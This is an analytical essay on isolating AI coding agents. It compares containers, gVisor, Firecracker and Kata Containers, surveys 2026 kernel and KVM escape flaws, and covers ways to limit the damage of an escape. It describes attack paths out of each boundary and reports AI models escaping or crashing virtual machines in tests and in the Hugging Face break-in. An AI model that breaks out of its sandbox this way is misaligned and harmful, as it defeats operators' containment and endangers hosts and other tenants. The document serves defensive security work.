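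In April 2026, Superuser, an open-source infrastructure publication, reported on a panel of engineers who think untrusted agent code needs its own kernel. Xu Wang, who founded the Kata Containers project, argued that nobody can vouch for code that a model writes, so operators should treat it as cloud providers treat code from customers they don't know. Zvonko Kaiser of NVIDIA said, "If it's shared, it's vulnerable." He would sandbox any workload that an operator doesn't trust completely, which he says is every workload. Janet Kuo, who maintains parts of Kubernetes at Google, thinks agents that only summarise text may be fine in ordinary containers, but those that run generated code or shell commands need a stricter boundary.

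### Official guidance

British government advice favoured this view before coding agents existed. *Cloud Security Guidance* (2014, since withdrawn), from CESG, then the government's authority on information security, told users of public clouds to assume that an adversary could legitimately buy the service "next door". If the two shared an operating system, the adversary would have a large attack surface, whereas hardware virtualisation offered more confidence. CESG still warned that services built on hypervisors would never be free of vulnerabilities.

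The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published guidance on containers in February 2024 (LexisNexis, 2024). According to *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain et al., 2026), the NCSC considers the separation that a kernel enforces between containers generally not a strong boundary on its own. The NCSC recommends a hypervisor as the bare minimum, with containers inside it to remove network access and other privileges that the workload doesn't need.

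Most of the researchers behind the paper work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. They advise agent developers to treat "plain Docker isolation" as insufficient by default. Their experiments support this only in part, because they deliberately gave each container a known weakness of a kind that they say careful configuration and timely patching would deal with. They didn't test a patched, hardened container or study escapes from virtual machines. Still, they ran every test container inside a virtual machine, the arrangement the NCSC recommends.

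Souppaya, Morello and Scarfone (2017), in the US standards agency NIST's *Application container security guide* (SP 800-190), list a large attack surface and a shared kernel as separate risks to the host, as reproduced in Sysdig's *NIST 800-190 Application Security Guide*, a vendor's companion. MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, connects the two risks. It explains that a kernel typically exposes more code to attack than a hypervisor does, so engineers generally consider containers the weaker form of isolation. Microsoft takes a stricter position for Windows, stating that only containers isolated by a hypervisor provide a security boundary, according to raesene (2022) in *PCI Kubernetes Section9 Runtime Security*.

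An operator can follow the advice to use a hypervisor and still gain little. A rented cloud machine is usually a virtual machine, so an operator who runs fifty customers' agents in containers on one already uses a hypervisor. That hypervisor protects the cloud provider and its other clients, but the fifty customers still share a kernel. The Australian Cyber Security Centre, the NCSC and four other agencies warn in joint guidance that poor segmentation between agent environments lets an attacker move from one to the next. To prevent that, the operator needs a separate kernel for each customer or, better, for each session.

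### A file read in gVisor

The designs differ in how much of a request reaches the host. If the agent's program opens and reads a spreadsheet in an ordinary container, the host's kernel handles the entire request.

gVisor, which Google developed, puts a program called the Sentry between the two. The Sentry is the user-space kernel. It runs in user mode on the host and implements much of Linux's system call interface itself. Its developers wrote it in Go, a language that normally prevents the out-of-bounds writes that are common in C.

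1. The program makes a system call to open the spreadsheet. The processor enters the host's kernel, where by default a seccomp rule stops the call and passes control to the Sentry.
2. The Sentry looks up the name in its own directory tree and checks permissions against its own records of the program's user.
3. If the file is on the host, the Sentry gets access through the gofer, a companion process that can reach only the files meant for this container.
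4. When the program reads the file, the Sentry makes a read call of its own. The host's kernel fetches the data, using the host's page cache.
5. The Sentry gives the bytes to the program, which continues as if Linux had answered.

gVisor's Sentry carries out a program's system calls in its own code and, when it needs the host, makes a new and usually simpler request. Catalyst Cloud, a cloud provider, describes gVisor as answering a system call, passing it to the host or ignoring it, but "passing" is loose because the Sentry doesn't forward the original call.

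The Sentry handles many requests without the host's help. For example, a pipe between two programs in the sandbox exists in the Sentry's memory, so an attacker can't use it to reach the host's pipe code, where the Dirty Pipe vulnerability was. A filter couldn't offer this protection without breaking ordinary software. However, the host still supplies the sandbox's memory, so gVisor can't shield the host's memory management as fully. A second seccomp filter restricts the Sentry to the host calls it needs.

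### The same read in Firecracker

Firecracker, which Amazon developed for its Lambda service, uses the processor's virtualisation features to run a guest virtual machine. It is a virtual machine monitor, an ordinary host process that works with KVM, the part of the host's kernel that lets Linux act as a hypervisor. Firecracker emulates a handful of devices for the guest, including a disk and a network card. The processor translates every memory address the guest uses through a table that the host controls, so the guest can't address any page of host memory that isn't in the table.

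1. The guest's kernel handles the system call, as in any virtual machine, and the read ends there if the contents are in its own page cache.
2. Otherwise, the guest's kernel writes a request in a queue in its own memory. The request gives a position on the virtual disk, a length and a place for the data.
3. The guest's kernel signals the virtual disk. This makes the processor leave the guest, and KVM wakes Firecracker.
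4. Firecracker checks that the request stays inside the disk and the guest's memory. It then reads that part of the disk image with a host system call and puts the data in the guest's memory.
5. KVM notifies the guest's kernel, which completes the read.

The host receives a request for some bytes at some position. The request doesn't include the spreadsheet's name, and the host doesn't control who may open the file. A monitor can check such a request far more easily than the kernel can check every request a Linux program might make.

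### The jailer

An attacker might still find a mistake in step 4 and take control of Firecracker, so Amazon supplies the jailer, a small program that confines Firecracker before it starts. The jailer begins as the root user. It prepares a directory that holds only what this virtual machine needs, enters a new mount namespace and makes that directory its root directory. It puts itself in a cgroup with the operator's limits and can enter separate PID and network namespaces. It then switches to an unprivileged user and replaces itself with Firecracker. Before any guest code runs, Firecracker adds seccomp filters to its own threads, with a different filter for each type.

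These are the same tools that make a container, but they suit Firecracker better than an agent because Firecracker is a single program with a narrow task, and its developers know in advance which system calls each thread needs. The protection isn't automatic, since an operator can start Firecracker without the jailer.

### Kata Containers

Kata Containers lets existing container tools run containers inside virtual machines. An operator asks Kubernetes to run an image as usual. Kata starts a virtual machine for the pod, the group of containers that Kubernetes manages as a unit. A helper program inside the virtual machine then sets up each container with namespaces and cgroups. Kata can use Firecracker as its virtual machine monitor or a more general one such as QEMU, which supports more devices and contains more code.

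Unlike Firecracker, the setup that Red Hat describes keeps the spreadsheet in a host directory that Kata shares with the guest. The guest's kernel still receives the system call and checks its own cache, but if it needs data from the host, it sends a request about a file, and a process on the host carries it out. This avoids building a disk image for each container, but the host process has to handle names, links and permissions from a possibly hostile guest, which exposes more to an attacker than a virtual disk does. The host crash in Bottomley's project came through such an interface.

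### What the attacker has to break

IDLab Discover's *Trusting your containers* (2023) points out that an attacker who escapes a container inside a microVM is still stuck in the microVM. The table gives the usual order of attack for code already running in each sandbox.

| Boundary | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary container | The host's kernel, through any permitted system call | – | – |
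| gVisor | The Sentry | The host's kernel, through the calls the Sentry may make | – |
| Firecracker with the jailer | The guest's kernel | Firecracker's device code | The host's kernel, through the calls Firecracker may make |
| Kata Containers | The guest's kernel, from inside a container | The monitor or the file-sharing process | Whatever confines that process on the host |

The first step in attacking a virtual machine, taking control of the guest kernel, may require no effort. Operators often give a coding agent root so that it can install packages, and root in a guest can often load code into the guest's kernel. The NCSC's inner container helps by making that step harder.

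There is also a shortcut. KVM is part of the host's kernel, so an attacker who can exploit KVM directly from the guest skips both Firecracker and its jail. If the flaws are independent, an attacker's chance of reaching the host is roughly

*P* ≈ *g* × (*m* × *h* + *k*)

where *g* is the chance of controlling the guest's kernel, *m* of having a usable flaw in the monitor, *h* of having one in the host's kernel that works from inside the jail, and *k* of having one in KVM. With invented values of 1 for *g*, 0.1 for *m* and *h*, and 0.02 for *k*, *P* is 3%. If Firecracker ran as root with no jail or filters, *h* would be 1 and *P* would be 12%. The jail removes most of the first risk but has no effect on the second, so in this example KVM accounts for two-thirds of what remains. Real attackers don't draw flaws independently, and a well-funded one may hold several.

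### Copy Fail as a test

Copy Fail is a good test because almost any Linux guest could have had the flaw. CERT/CC judges that an attacker can't use the flaw to get directly from guest to host, because the hardware keeps guest and host memory separate.

Suppose two Firecracker guests start from the same read-only disk image, and code in the first uses Copy Fail to change four bytes of a cached program. The change is made only in the first guest's memory. That guest's kernel hasn't marked the page as dirty, so it never sends the change to the virtual disk, and if it did, the write would fail because the disk is read-only. The host's cached copy of the image doesn't change, so the second guest reads the original program, whereas a second container on a shared kernel would read the altered one.

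The argument depends on the guest being unable to write to the host's page cache. Some virtual machine systems save memory by mapping the host's cached pages directly into the guest, in which case the host must mark those pages read-only in the page table the processor checks.

In gVisor the attack should fail earlier. The Sentry doesn't offer encryption sockets, so the program can't make the request that leads to the flawed code in the host's kernel.

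Red Hat's test is consistent with CERT/CC's judgement, but it didn't show that a hypervisor can contain an attacker who controls the guest kernel. When researchers ran the exploit in an ordinary container, another container on the same machine read the altered file. In the Kata pod, the exploit failed to alter the page cache, which Red Hat attributes to the shared filesystem, so the guest kernel was never compromised. Red Hat also lists the host as "compromised" in the run without a virtual machine, but the evidence it describes is the altered file in a neighbouring container. The way the hardware separates memory is a firmer basis for CERT/CC's judgement.

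The timing makes this a strong case for a separate kernel. Docker blocked the flaw only after it became public, whereas separate guest kernels contained it throughout, although nobody had designed them with this flaw in mind. Operators still had to patch, because until they did, an attacker could become root in a guest and take whatever it held, including the files of any other customer whose container shared that guest. An attacker with a second flaw, in the monitor or in KVM, could also have broken out of the guest.

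### What a second kernel costs

| | gVisor | Firecracker | Kata Containers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up | Starts processes, with no guest kernel to boot | Boots a small kernel | Boots a kernel, then starts a container in it |
| Extra memory | The Sentry and the gofer | The monitor, a kernel and a page cache | The same, plus helper processes |
| System calls | Slower, as the Sentry has to intercept them | Close to normal | Close to normal |
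| Uncached file reads | Through the Sentry | Through a virtual disk | Through a virtual disk or shared directory |
| GPU | Forwards checked requests to the host's NVIDIA driver | Designed without GPU access | Can assign a GPU to one guest |
| On a rented virtual machine | Works normally | Needs nested virtualisation | Needs nested virtualisation |

The best-known microVM performance figures are Firecracker's. *Containers Became the Unit of Speed*, a 2026 Cloud Native Now article, repeats the project's claims that a microVM boots in under 125 milliseconds with less than 5 MiB of overhead, and that one host can create up to 150 microVMs a second. Firecracker's developers were already giving these figures in 2020, so the figures describe old versions on old machines. The 5 MiB covers the monitor but not the memory the guest uses, and the agent's tools may still have to start after the guest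 boots.

Even at the old boot time of 125 milliseconds, starting one machine and keeping it for a ten-minute session takes only about 0.02% of the session. If a harness started a new machine for each of 300 commands, booting them all would take about 38 seconds.

Memory is the larger overhead. Suppose a hundred sessions each read the same 300 MB of program files. Ordinary containers share one cached copy, but a hundred guests can each hold their own, for a total of 30 GB. The extra copies come from removing the sharing that carried Copy Fail from one container to the next. Guests can also be slower to return memory. When a test in a container finishes, the host can reuse its memory at once, but a guest's kernel may keep the freed memory unless the operator has set it up to give it back. Agents use memory in short bursts, so this could leave a lot of it idle.

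How much a sandbox slows a program depends on what the program does. A program that mostly calculates makes few system calls and runs at nearly full speed in any of these sandboxes. gVisor most slows software that opens thousands of small files, such as Git, package managers and large builds. In a virtual machine, the guest kernel handles these calls without leaving the guest if the files are already in its cache.

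Many agents don't need a GPU in the sandbox, because the model runs elsewhere. If the agent's task is to train or test models, how the sandbox provides a GPU affects security. gVisor shares a GPU by exposing part of a large driver in the host's kernel. Kata can assign a physical GPU to a guest, which runs its own driver, but other guests can't use that GPU at the same time unless the hardware can be partitioned.

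Nested virtualisation means running one virtual machine inside another. The cloud provider has to permit it, and the inner machine runs more slowly because the outer hypervisor handles some of its exits. On Catalyst Cloud's service, Kata needs nested virtualisation, while gVisor needs only its own program. An operator can instead rent whole physical machines, but this makes sense only with enough sessions to fill them.

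These systems take work to maintain. Northflank warns that kernel updates break gVisor and Kata and that performance can suddenly get worse. It sells hosted isolation, so it benefits if customers find the work daunting, but the complaint is plausible. Monitoring is also harder, because a host tool that watches system calls records the few that Firecracker makes and not the agent's commands. Logs from inside the guest aren't a full replacement, since Kaiser doubts that anyone can rely on an untrusted agent to report on itself. Kuo's project monitors the sandbox's lifecycle from outside for that reason.

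### The reply from density and compatibility

Marchand and colleagues note that much open-source agent software and the tools on developers' own machines use Docker for performance and compatibility, while the largest hosting companies typically use microVMs or gVisor. Defenders of containers can point out that those companies employ kernel engineers and fill their machines with strangers' code. A small firm that runs its own agents has no kernel engineers, doesn't host strangers' code, and pays for the extra memory that duplicated caches use. Wang accepts part of this argument. He told the panel that agent sandboxes have to be "efficient and affordable" as well as secure.

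Compatibility is a stronger argument against gVisor than against virtual machines. The Sentry reimplements Linux, so a program that depends on an unusual kernel feature can fail in it. A virtual machine runs a real Linux kernel and can do things that a hardened container can't. For example, each of Docker's agent sandboxes has a private Docker service inside a microVM, so an agent can build and run containers without access to the host's control socket. Cloud Native Now reports that Docker recommends ordinary containers for lightweight packaging and microVMs for autonomous software that needs Docker's full powers but can't be trusted with the host.

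Garrett's objection that someone has to update the kernel in every virtual machine image is also weaker now. Firecracker boots a kernel file that the operator supplies, and Kata normally provides the guest kernel separately from the container image. The operator can therefore patch the guest kernel by replacing one file, and each new session starts with the fix. Running sessions keep the old kernel until they end, and the host kernel still needs its own patches.

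Some operators have to run untrusted code on a shared kernel. iVision, a security consultancy, considers a designer who would prefer to run untrusted applications on a separate kernel, "or better yet, on entirely separate hardware", but whose employer rules out both. In that case, container controls are the best protection available.

The argument for density is strongest when everything on the host belongs to one party and the host holds nothing that the sandbox doesn't, because an attacker who escapes then gains very little. CESG likewise wrote in 2014 that a private cloud with well-known, low-risk users may need little assurance of separation, but that one processing untrusted or very sensitive data may need more. A company's own coding agents can need more even if every user is an employee, because the agents install packages from strangers, and the build machine they share often holds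 the keys for publishing the company's software.

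## The case for planning on escape even from a virtual machine

Any code that reaches the host of a build machine, including code that started in a virtual machine, puts the publishing keys there at risk. Artem Dinaburg of Trail of Bits, a security research company, thinks operators should plan for such an escape. In *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (August 2026), he writes that nobody can still assume "a mere VM" will contain a sufficiently advanced agent. He would treat such an agent as an advanced persistent threat, the industry's term for skilled attackers, often working for a government, who stay with one target for months and try another way in when the first fails.

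In Dinaburg's own test, an OpenAI model for security work escaped from a general-purpose virtual machine three times by his count, though one of these was really a crash of the host. The model failed to escape from Firecracker, but it crashed the host there too. Dinaburg calls Firecracker "a substantially harder target" and recommends it. Schneier (2026), a widely read security writer, is blunter, writing "It won't work" about relying on a virtual machine in his short post *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*.

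Dinaburg also argues, more generally, that the connections people need to use an agent give it possible ways out of the virtual machine. Users want to see its screen, move files in and out, and usually give it some network access. Code on the host has to handle whatever comes back, and even a display adds code that an attacker can exploit. For a long time Dinaburg would have ruled out an escape by these routes, and more recently he would have guessed that an agent might manage one after a while. If he is right that capable agents can now escape quickly, an operator can't rely on any single boundary on one machine, and something outside the machine has to limit the damage.

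### The work the host's kernel still does

A guest's kernel answers the agent's system calls, but it doesn't control the physical machine. ITLDC's *CVE-2026-99999*, a hosting company's advice to its customers, points out that the host's kernel still manages memory, networking and virtual network devices for every guest. The host's kernel also schedules each guest's virtual processors, which it treats as threads in an ordinary process.

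Network packets expose more of the host's kernel than the short disk requests that Firecracker checks. When a guest sends a packet, Firecracker passes it to the host's network code, which interprets it, including headers that the guest wrote. That code isn't part of Firecracker, so Firecracker's small size doesn't reduce this exposure.

PwnEscape (CVE-2026-99999), made public in October 2026, was a flaw in that network code. As Cybernews' *Critical Linux kernel vulnerability leads to full KVM escape* explains, a guest can leave the host to calculate a packet's checksum, a number that lets the receiver detect damage, and give it instructions for doing so. The host's kernel didn't check these instructions well enough, so a guest could make it alter part of a packet it had already checked. The kernel then relied on the outdated check. An attacker could use this to leak host memory, cause a crash,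 or run code on the host.

The fix makes the kernel drop such packets. Gerke reports in *Kritische Sicherheitslücke im Linux-Kernel* that the flaw dates back to Linux 2.6.27 in 2008. Gerke adds that the developer responsible describes the fix as an additional safeguard, with a fuller check of the guest's instructions still to come.

The flaw affected hosts that run KVM with the usual kind of virtual network card, including Firecracker hosts. iTnews reports that Amazon Web Services listed kernels from 4.4 to 6.18 as affected but said its EC2, Lambda and Fargate services were not. Operators who run their own KVM hosts had to update the host kernel and reboot, because no change inside a guest could fix the problem.

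AWS's assurance doesn't seem to cover customers who rent a whole physical machine from EC2 and run the host's kernel themselves. Vercel, a web hosting company, runs its agent sandboxes on such machines. Vercel (2026) offered up to $1 million in total to researchers who could break out of a sandbox, and told them to assume that an attacker already fully controlled the guest's kernel. Paulos Yibelo of pwn.ai, a security research firm, found PwnEscape during this contest and received $50,000, the maximum for one report.

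Accounts differ on how far he got. Cybernews' *Massive zero-day*, written before the details were public, cites a bounty notice that describes an escape to the EC2 host and access to other customers' data. According to Clubic's *Alerte maximale dans le cloud*, Vercel confirmed only a leak of host memory on its production systems, and the researchers took full control only of machines in their own lab. The notice probably described what the flaw made possible rather than what happened.

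The published demonstration also ran Firecracker as root and without its jailer, so taking over Firecracker gave the attacker root on the host. With the jailer, the same last step would have given the attacker an unprivileged process that could reach very little. The jailer might still not have contained the flaw, because the researchers also report controlled writes to the host kernel's memory, where the kernel keeps the records that confine Firecracker.

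PwnEscape therefore changes what *k* must cover in the rough formula for an escape from Firecracker, *P* ≈ *g* × (*m* × *h* + *k*). It was the chance of a usable flaw in KVM, and now it has to include flaws in the host's network code as well. If the invented value of *k* rises from 0.02 to 0.05 and the other values stay the same, *P* rises from 3% to 6%, and a better jail would not prevent the increase.

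### A virtual machine with the whole Mac inside

Claude Cowork failed in a different way in July 2026. When Cowork runs locally on a Mac, the agent works inside a Linux virtual machine as an ordinary user, behind a seccomp filter. Researchers at Accomplish AI found that Cowork also mounted the Mac's entire filesystem in the virtual machine, with read and write access. Only the guest's root user could see the mount.

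The barrier between the agent and the user's files was therefore the guest kernel's distinction between root and other users. A container on a shared kernel depends on the same kind of barrier. A recently disclosed flaw in the guest's kernel, pedit COW, let an ordinary user become root, and the filter allowed the agent to create the user namespace it needed to reach the flawed code. The Hacker News, a security news site, reports that the researchers could then read and write files all over the Mac with the logged-in user's permissions. Those files included SSH keys and cloud credentials. The attack did not require a flaw in the hypervisor or in macOS.

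Accomplish AI disclosed the problem, which it named SharedRoot, on 23 July. The company put the number of macOS users running local sessions at about 500,000, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's Claude Cowork could escape its local VM*.

Anthropic closed the report as "informative" and issued no fix. The only change, according to the fuller account in The Hacker News, was a newer version of Cowork that runs in the cloud by default, although the article mentions a patch early on. The new default puts most users' Macs out of reach, but users who choose local execution remain exposed. TechRadar's *It's not just OpenAI models escaping and running riot* calls this a partial mitigation and says local users have to harden their own configurations, which is a lot to ask of the office workers Anthropic built Cowork for.

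Oren Yomtov, who led the research, argues that faster patching won't solve the problem because another flaw of this type is always coming. He is probably right about the guest's kernel. But his company also recommends sharing only the folders the user has connected, which doesn't depend on the kernel. An attacker who becomes root in the guest then gains no further access to the user's files. The company's fallback, mounting the whole disk read-only, would protect the files from changes but leave the keys readable.

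Agents can also escape through the network. SC Media's *Dead drops in public* recounts the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The OpenAI models under test left their sandbox through a flaw in a package-download service they were allowed to use, not through the kernel. Vercel concludes that an agent needs only one network path that the designers overlooked to escape.

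### Making an escape worth less

Anthropic divides the risk of deploying an agent into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. It says better safeguards and training have steadily reduced the likelihood, while the possible damage grows with the agent's access. Planning for escape is mainly a way to limit that damage.

Their first measure is a disposable host that holds nothing of value. Signing keys, backups and the control system for other machines belong elsewhere. Dinaburg recommends a clean environment for each use and a limit on how long an agent can run. If the guest's code may have reached the host, the operator has to replace both, and so needs a quick way to rebuild the host from a trusted image.

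A stricter version gives each tenant, meaning each customer or other party with its own data, a separate host. Code that escapes then lands on a host that holds only that tenant's sessions. This can be expensive. Suppose 200 customers each run three 2 GB sessions at a time, or 1,200 GB in total. Five servers with 256 GB each could barely hold them all, but giving each customer a server would take 200. Renting a small virtual machine for each customer costs less and makes the cloud provider responsible for the outer boundary, including the response to flaws like PwnEscape.

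Credentials should be short-lived and limited to one purpose, such as a token that can update one code repository for ten minutes. It is safer still to keep them out of the sandbox, because, as Anthropic says, they then can't leak from it. In Vercel's design, a firewall outside the microVM can add credentials to outgoing requests. Hostile code can still misuse any request the firewall approves, but it can't copy the credential and use it later.

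However, Vercel runs this firewall on the same host as the microVM, so an attacker who takes over the host could presumably turn off the network rules and read the credentials. An operator who plans for escape would put the firewall and the credentials on another machine. The Hugging Face break-in shows why credentials matter after the first boundary fails. SC Media's *Why human-speed defense has failed*, a commentary on the incident, lists overly broad access and long-lived credentials among the weaknesses involved.

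Network access should cover only the destinations the task needs. The operator also has to treat each permitted service as part of the boundary, by patching it quickly and limiting its own access. For example, an attacker who breaks into a package service with full internet access gains that access too.

Dinaburg now considers a Linux distribution with rapid updates a requirement, because older distributions can take too long to adopt a fix, or never adopt it if nobody has labelled it as a security fix. Operators can sometimes apply a quicker stopgap. Clubic reports that after PwnEscape the hosting companies Netcup and Hetzner responded differently: Netcup began restarting its hosts to install the fix, while Hetzner first put a temporary filter in place. Disposable hosts make updates easier, since the operator can start new sessions on patched machines and retire the old machines as their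 sessions end.

A host crash should trigger an alert, because a failed attack on a kernel often crashes the machine. Both Dinaburg's test and the PwnEscape research crashed hosts. Many operators restart a crashed server automatically and resume its work, which would give hostile code another attempt. It would be safer to stop the sessions that were running, save the crash record and rebuild the host before using it again.

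### How much the virtual machine still helps

PwnEscape supports the claim that KVM's isolation was never perfect, but not Cybernews's stronger claim that KVM virtual machines "were never truly isolated". Guest kernels did confine Copy Fail, and E2B, which sells agent sandboxes that each have their own kernel, says the flaw didn't affect its product "by design".

The flaws that threaten containers also tend to require less of an attacker. AWS's *"Dirty Frag" and other issues in Amazon Linux kernels* (2026) says an attacker could use that class of flaw on systems that let ordinary users create certain sockets or user namespaces. UW–Madison's *Linux Kernel Privilege Escalation to Root Vulnerabilities Tracker* lists at least six other flaws, dated 19 May to 3 July 2026, that let a local user become root and have public exploits. One is in epoll, which programs use to wait for many files or connections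 at once. Operators can hardly block epoll, because Node.js and much other server software depend on it.

Not all of these flaws let code escape from a hardened container. Pedit COW, for example, needed a user namespace in the Cowork attack, and Docker's default filter stops a container from creating one.

Flaws that let a guest attack its host usually require narrower conditions. ITScape, from June, affects only hosts with Arm processors, according to VPNCentral's *PoC Released for ITScape Linux Kernel KVM Escape Vulnerability*. Januscape, from July, had been in KVM since 2010. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says in SC Media's *Linux bug dormant for 16 years can cause a VM escape* that most deployments never run the flawed code, but that nested virtualization brings it back into use. Arnold (2026) says in Ubuntu's notice, *Januscape vulnerability CVE-2026-53359 mitigations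 available*, that the public exploit demonstrates a host crash.

Also in July, *Linux kernel CVEs published since 2026-07-01* (Sultan, 2026) sorted 481 new kernel flaws by urgency and found no industry-wide emergency. Sultan considers a few of them urgent for particular users. One of these lets a guest become root on the host, but only if the guest runs under SEV-SNP, an AMD feature meant to protect a guest's memory from its host. In August, Hyunwoo Kim, who discovered Januscape, published another flaw, Zapscape. The Hacker News (2026) quotes him as saying that an attacker would have to adapt his exploit to the host before it would run in a cloud.

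The November flaw, which Yomtov also found, is harder to dismiss. TecAdmin's *CVE-2026-99312 KVM Escape & NoisyTCP CVE-2026-99288* reports that researchers read roughly 127 GB of memory on a host belonging to the cloud provider DigitalOcean, through the company's bounty programme. Root.cz's *Chyba v KVM na procesorech AMD* advised operators to make the flaw unreachable by turning off nested virtualization until fixed kernels were available.

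| Flaw | Made public in 2026 | Processor of the host | Other main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| ITScape | June | Arm | – |
| Januscape | July | Intel or AMD | Nested virtualization |
| CVE-2026-53360 | July | AMD | Guest runs under SEV-SNP |
| Zapscape | August | AMD, for the public exploit | Nested virtualization, privileged guest |
| PwnEscape | October | Not tied to one type | The usual virtual network card |
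| CVE-2026-99312 | November | AMD | Nested virtualization, root in the guest |

A host with Intel processors and nested virtualization turned off would have avoided all of these except PwnEscape. An operator who runs agents on physical machines can often choose that setup, since few agents need to start virtual machines. Requiring an attacker to have root in the guest offers little protection, because operators often give coding agents root.

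The table covers only published flaws in the host's kernel. General-purpose monitors such as QEMU also have flaws, and Dinaburg's model found several that were previously unreported. The cost of finding such flaws may also be falling. Google paid $250,000 for Januscape, which suggests that they were hard to find, but pwn.ai says it found PwnEscape in three days with less than $700 in model fees. That figure excludes the cost of its researchers' work directing the model and checking its results.

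This evidence supports Dinaburg's advice better than it supports Schneier's summary. A separate kernel stops some attacks and makes others harder, and a stripped-down monitor helps further, but neither makes it safe to leave valuable keys on the host.

The expected loss from an attack is the probability of an escape multiplied by the damage it does, so an operator can gain more by moving publishing keys off the host than by replacing a container with a microVM. Suppose, with invented figures, that code escapes from a hardened container in 10% of serious attacks and from a microVM in 3%. An escape costs $1 million if the host holds the keys and $50,000 if it doesn't. The expected loss from a serious attack is then $30,000 for a microVM on a host with the keys and $5,000 for a container on a host without them. For a microVM on a host without the keys, it is $1,500.

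## How often usable kernel flaws appear and how long they stay open

The escape rates in that calculation are invented, and people disagree about what the real numbers are. They disagree first about how much of the time a given host has a kernel flaw that contained code can reach and use. If it is a few days a year, a hardened container is a reasonable boundary for much agent work. If it is several months, the code needs its own kernel, and the operator also has to worry about the host's kernel underneath. The total depends on how often such flaws appear and how long each stays open on that host.

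### What 5,976 flaws amount to

In September 2026 Depthfirst, a company that uses AI to find security flaws, said that containers are no longer a security boundary. Cybernews' *Onslaught of Linux kernel bugs forces cyber pros to rethink security boundaries* cites Depthfirst's count of 5,976 kernel vulnerabilities published since the start of the year, or more than 22 a day. If one in a hundred let code escape from a container, operators would face a new escape every four or five days.

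The number of kernel CVEs mostly reflects how kernel developers assign them. The developers have issued their own CVE numbers since February 2024, and they give one to nearly every fix that could conceivably affect security. They reason that almost any kernel bug might turn out to be exploitable, and that whoever fixes it often can't tell. A CVE number used to mean that somebody had argued that the bug was a security problem, but now it means little more than that a bug was fixed, so a comparison with the years before 2024 mainly shows the change of policy.

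The 481 flaws that Sultan sorted in July include a spurious warning, wrong readings from a performance counter, and a bug that affects only kernels built without swap support. Many others are in drivers for hardware that most servers don't have. Sultan, who works on the kernel at the Linux supplier CIQ, used Anthropic's models to set aside 214 flaws based on their descriptions alone, 204 more based on the fixes, and 36 after a detailed analysis. The other 27 went through a round of analysis aimed at refuting each finding. Nine were judged serious, but only in particular setups.

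If the same proportion held for all 5,976, about 112 would be serious. But most of the nine wouldn't help code in a container. Some require the attacker to control a file server or share a local network with the target, and one requires access to the host's controls for virtual machines. The one most likely to help is a flaw in the client for 9P, a file-sharing protocol. Any local user can reach that flaw if someone has mounted a 9P share.

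Sultan's sorting also leaves out flaws that matter. Sultan dismisses CVE-2026-53359, the July KVM flaw known as Januscape, because the developers had already fixed it "upstream", in their own source code. An upstream fix doesn't protect a host until the host's Linux distribution, such as Ubuntu or Debian, has included it and the operator has installed it.

Severity scores don't show which flaws are usable from inside a container. Copy Fail scored 7.8 out of 10. OSV's *CVE-2026-72018* (2026) gives the same score to a flaw that requires a privilege Docker withholds by default, and OSV's *CVE-2026-80521* (2026) also gives 7.8 to a flaw that works from an ordinary container.

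### Measures closer to the question

gVisor keeps a list of high-impact kernel flaws that matter for Kubernetes, based on Google's security bulletins. It has 17 for 2022, 13 for 2023, 20 for 2024, 28 for 2025 and 25 so far for 2026, which seems to be on course for about 42. That would be one every nine days. The project uses the list to show what its sandbox stops, so it has a reason to include doubtful cases, and a hardened container would block some of them too. The rise may also be partly due to closer attention, since the list has only one flaw each for 2016, 2017 and 2020. Even so, a few dozen a year is a much better starting point than several thousand.

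Google's kernelCTF competition pays researchers who break into a current kernel that Google sets up as a target. A win proves the kernel had a usable flaw that day, while a CVE number alone doesn't prove that a flaw is usable. Researchers at the security firm Nebula earned about $92,000 for GhostLock, a flaw in the code that programs use to coordinate their threads. They say their exploit escapes containers and works about 97% of the time, though Private DevOps, which reports the figures, didn't reproduce them. The number of wins depends on the prizes and rules, and researchers can hold an exploit back for a later round, so it isn't a count of usable flaws.

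CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws is a poor guide to when attacks happened. stack.watch's *Linux Kernel*, which copies the catalogue's kernel entries, shows that CISA added a flaw from 2010 and another from 2014 on the same day in May 2023. CISA also can't list a flaw as exploited until someone notices an attack, and Copy Fail leaves no trace on the disk. UW–Madison lists public exploits for all nine entries in its tracker but marks only Copy Fail and the epoll flaw as exploited.

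The narrowest count includes only flaws that someone has claimed allow an escape from a container to the host. The Hacker News' *Exploit Released for Unpatched Ubuntu Linux Flaw Enabling Host-Root Container Escape* (2026) names three between April and September: Copy Fail, GhostLock and CVE-2026-80521. Whether Copy Fail belongs on that list depends on the setup. A Red Hat engineer used it to become root in an OpenShift container almost immediately, but couldn't reach the host. Two or three in five months is a minimum, since it leaves out flaws whose finders made no public claim.

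### The main flaws of 2026

A dash marks a detail that the publications named in this section don't give.

| Flaw | Introduced | Found by | What the attacker needs | Fixed upstream | Made public | Distribution fixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy Fail | 2017 | A researcher with an AI tool | A local account | By 22 April | 29 April | SUSE by 6 May; an Ubuntu kernel for Azure on 27 May |
| Dirty Frag (two flaws) | 2017 and 2023 | A researcher | A user namespace for one, a particular module for the other | After disclosure | 7 May | After disclosure |
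| Fragnesia | 2018 or later | – | A user namespace, at least for the public exploit | – | 13 May | By July |
| DirtyDecrypt | – | – | A local account and the RxRPC module | – | Mid-May | By July |
| GhostLock | About 2011 | Researchers with AI help | A local account | By July | July | Uneven |
| CVE-2026-72018 | Between versions 6.1 and 6.12 | XBOW's AI system | Network administration rights over the host | July | 15 August | Debian 13, in version 6.12.100 |
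| CVE-2026-80521 | 2024 | Depthfirst's AI model and, separately, an OpenAI researcher | Any process in an ordinary container | 6 August | 26 August; exploit on 22 September | None from Ubuntu by 23 September |
| ZDI-CAN-33367 | – | – | A local account and probably a user namespace | Not by 24 October | 20–21 October | AlmaLinux testing a fix on 23 October |

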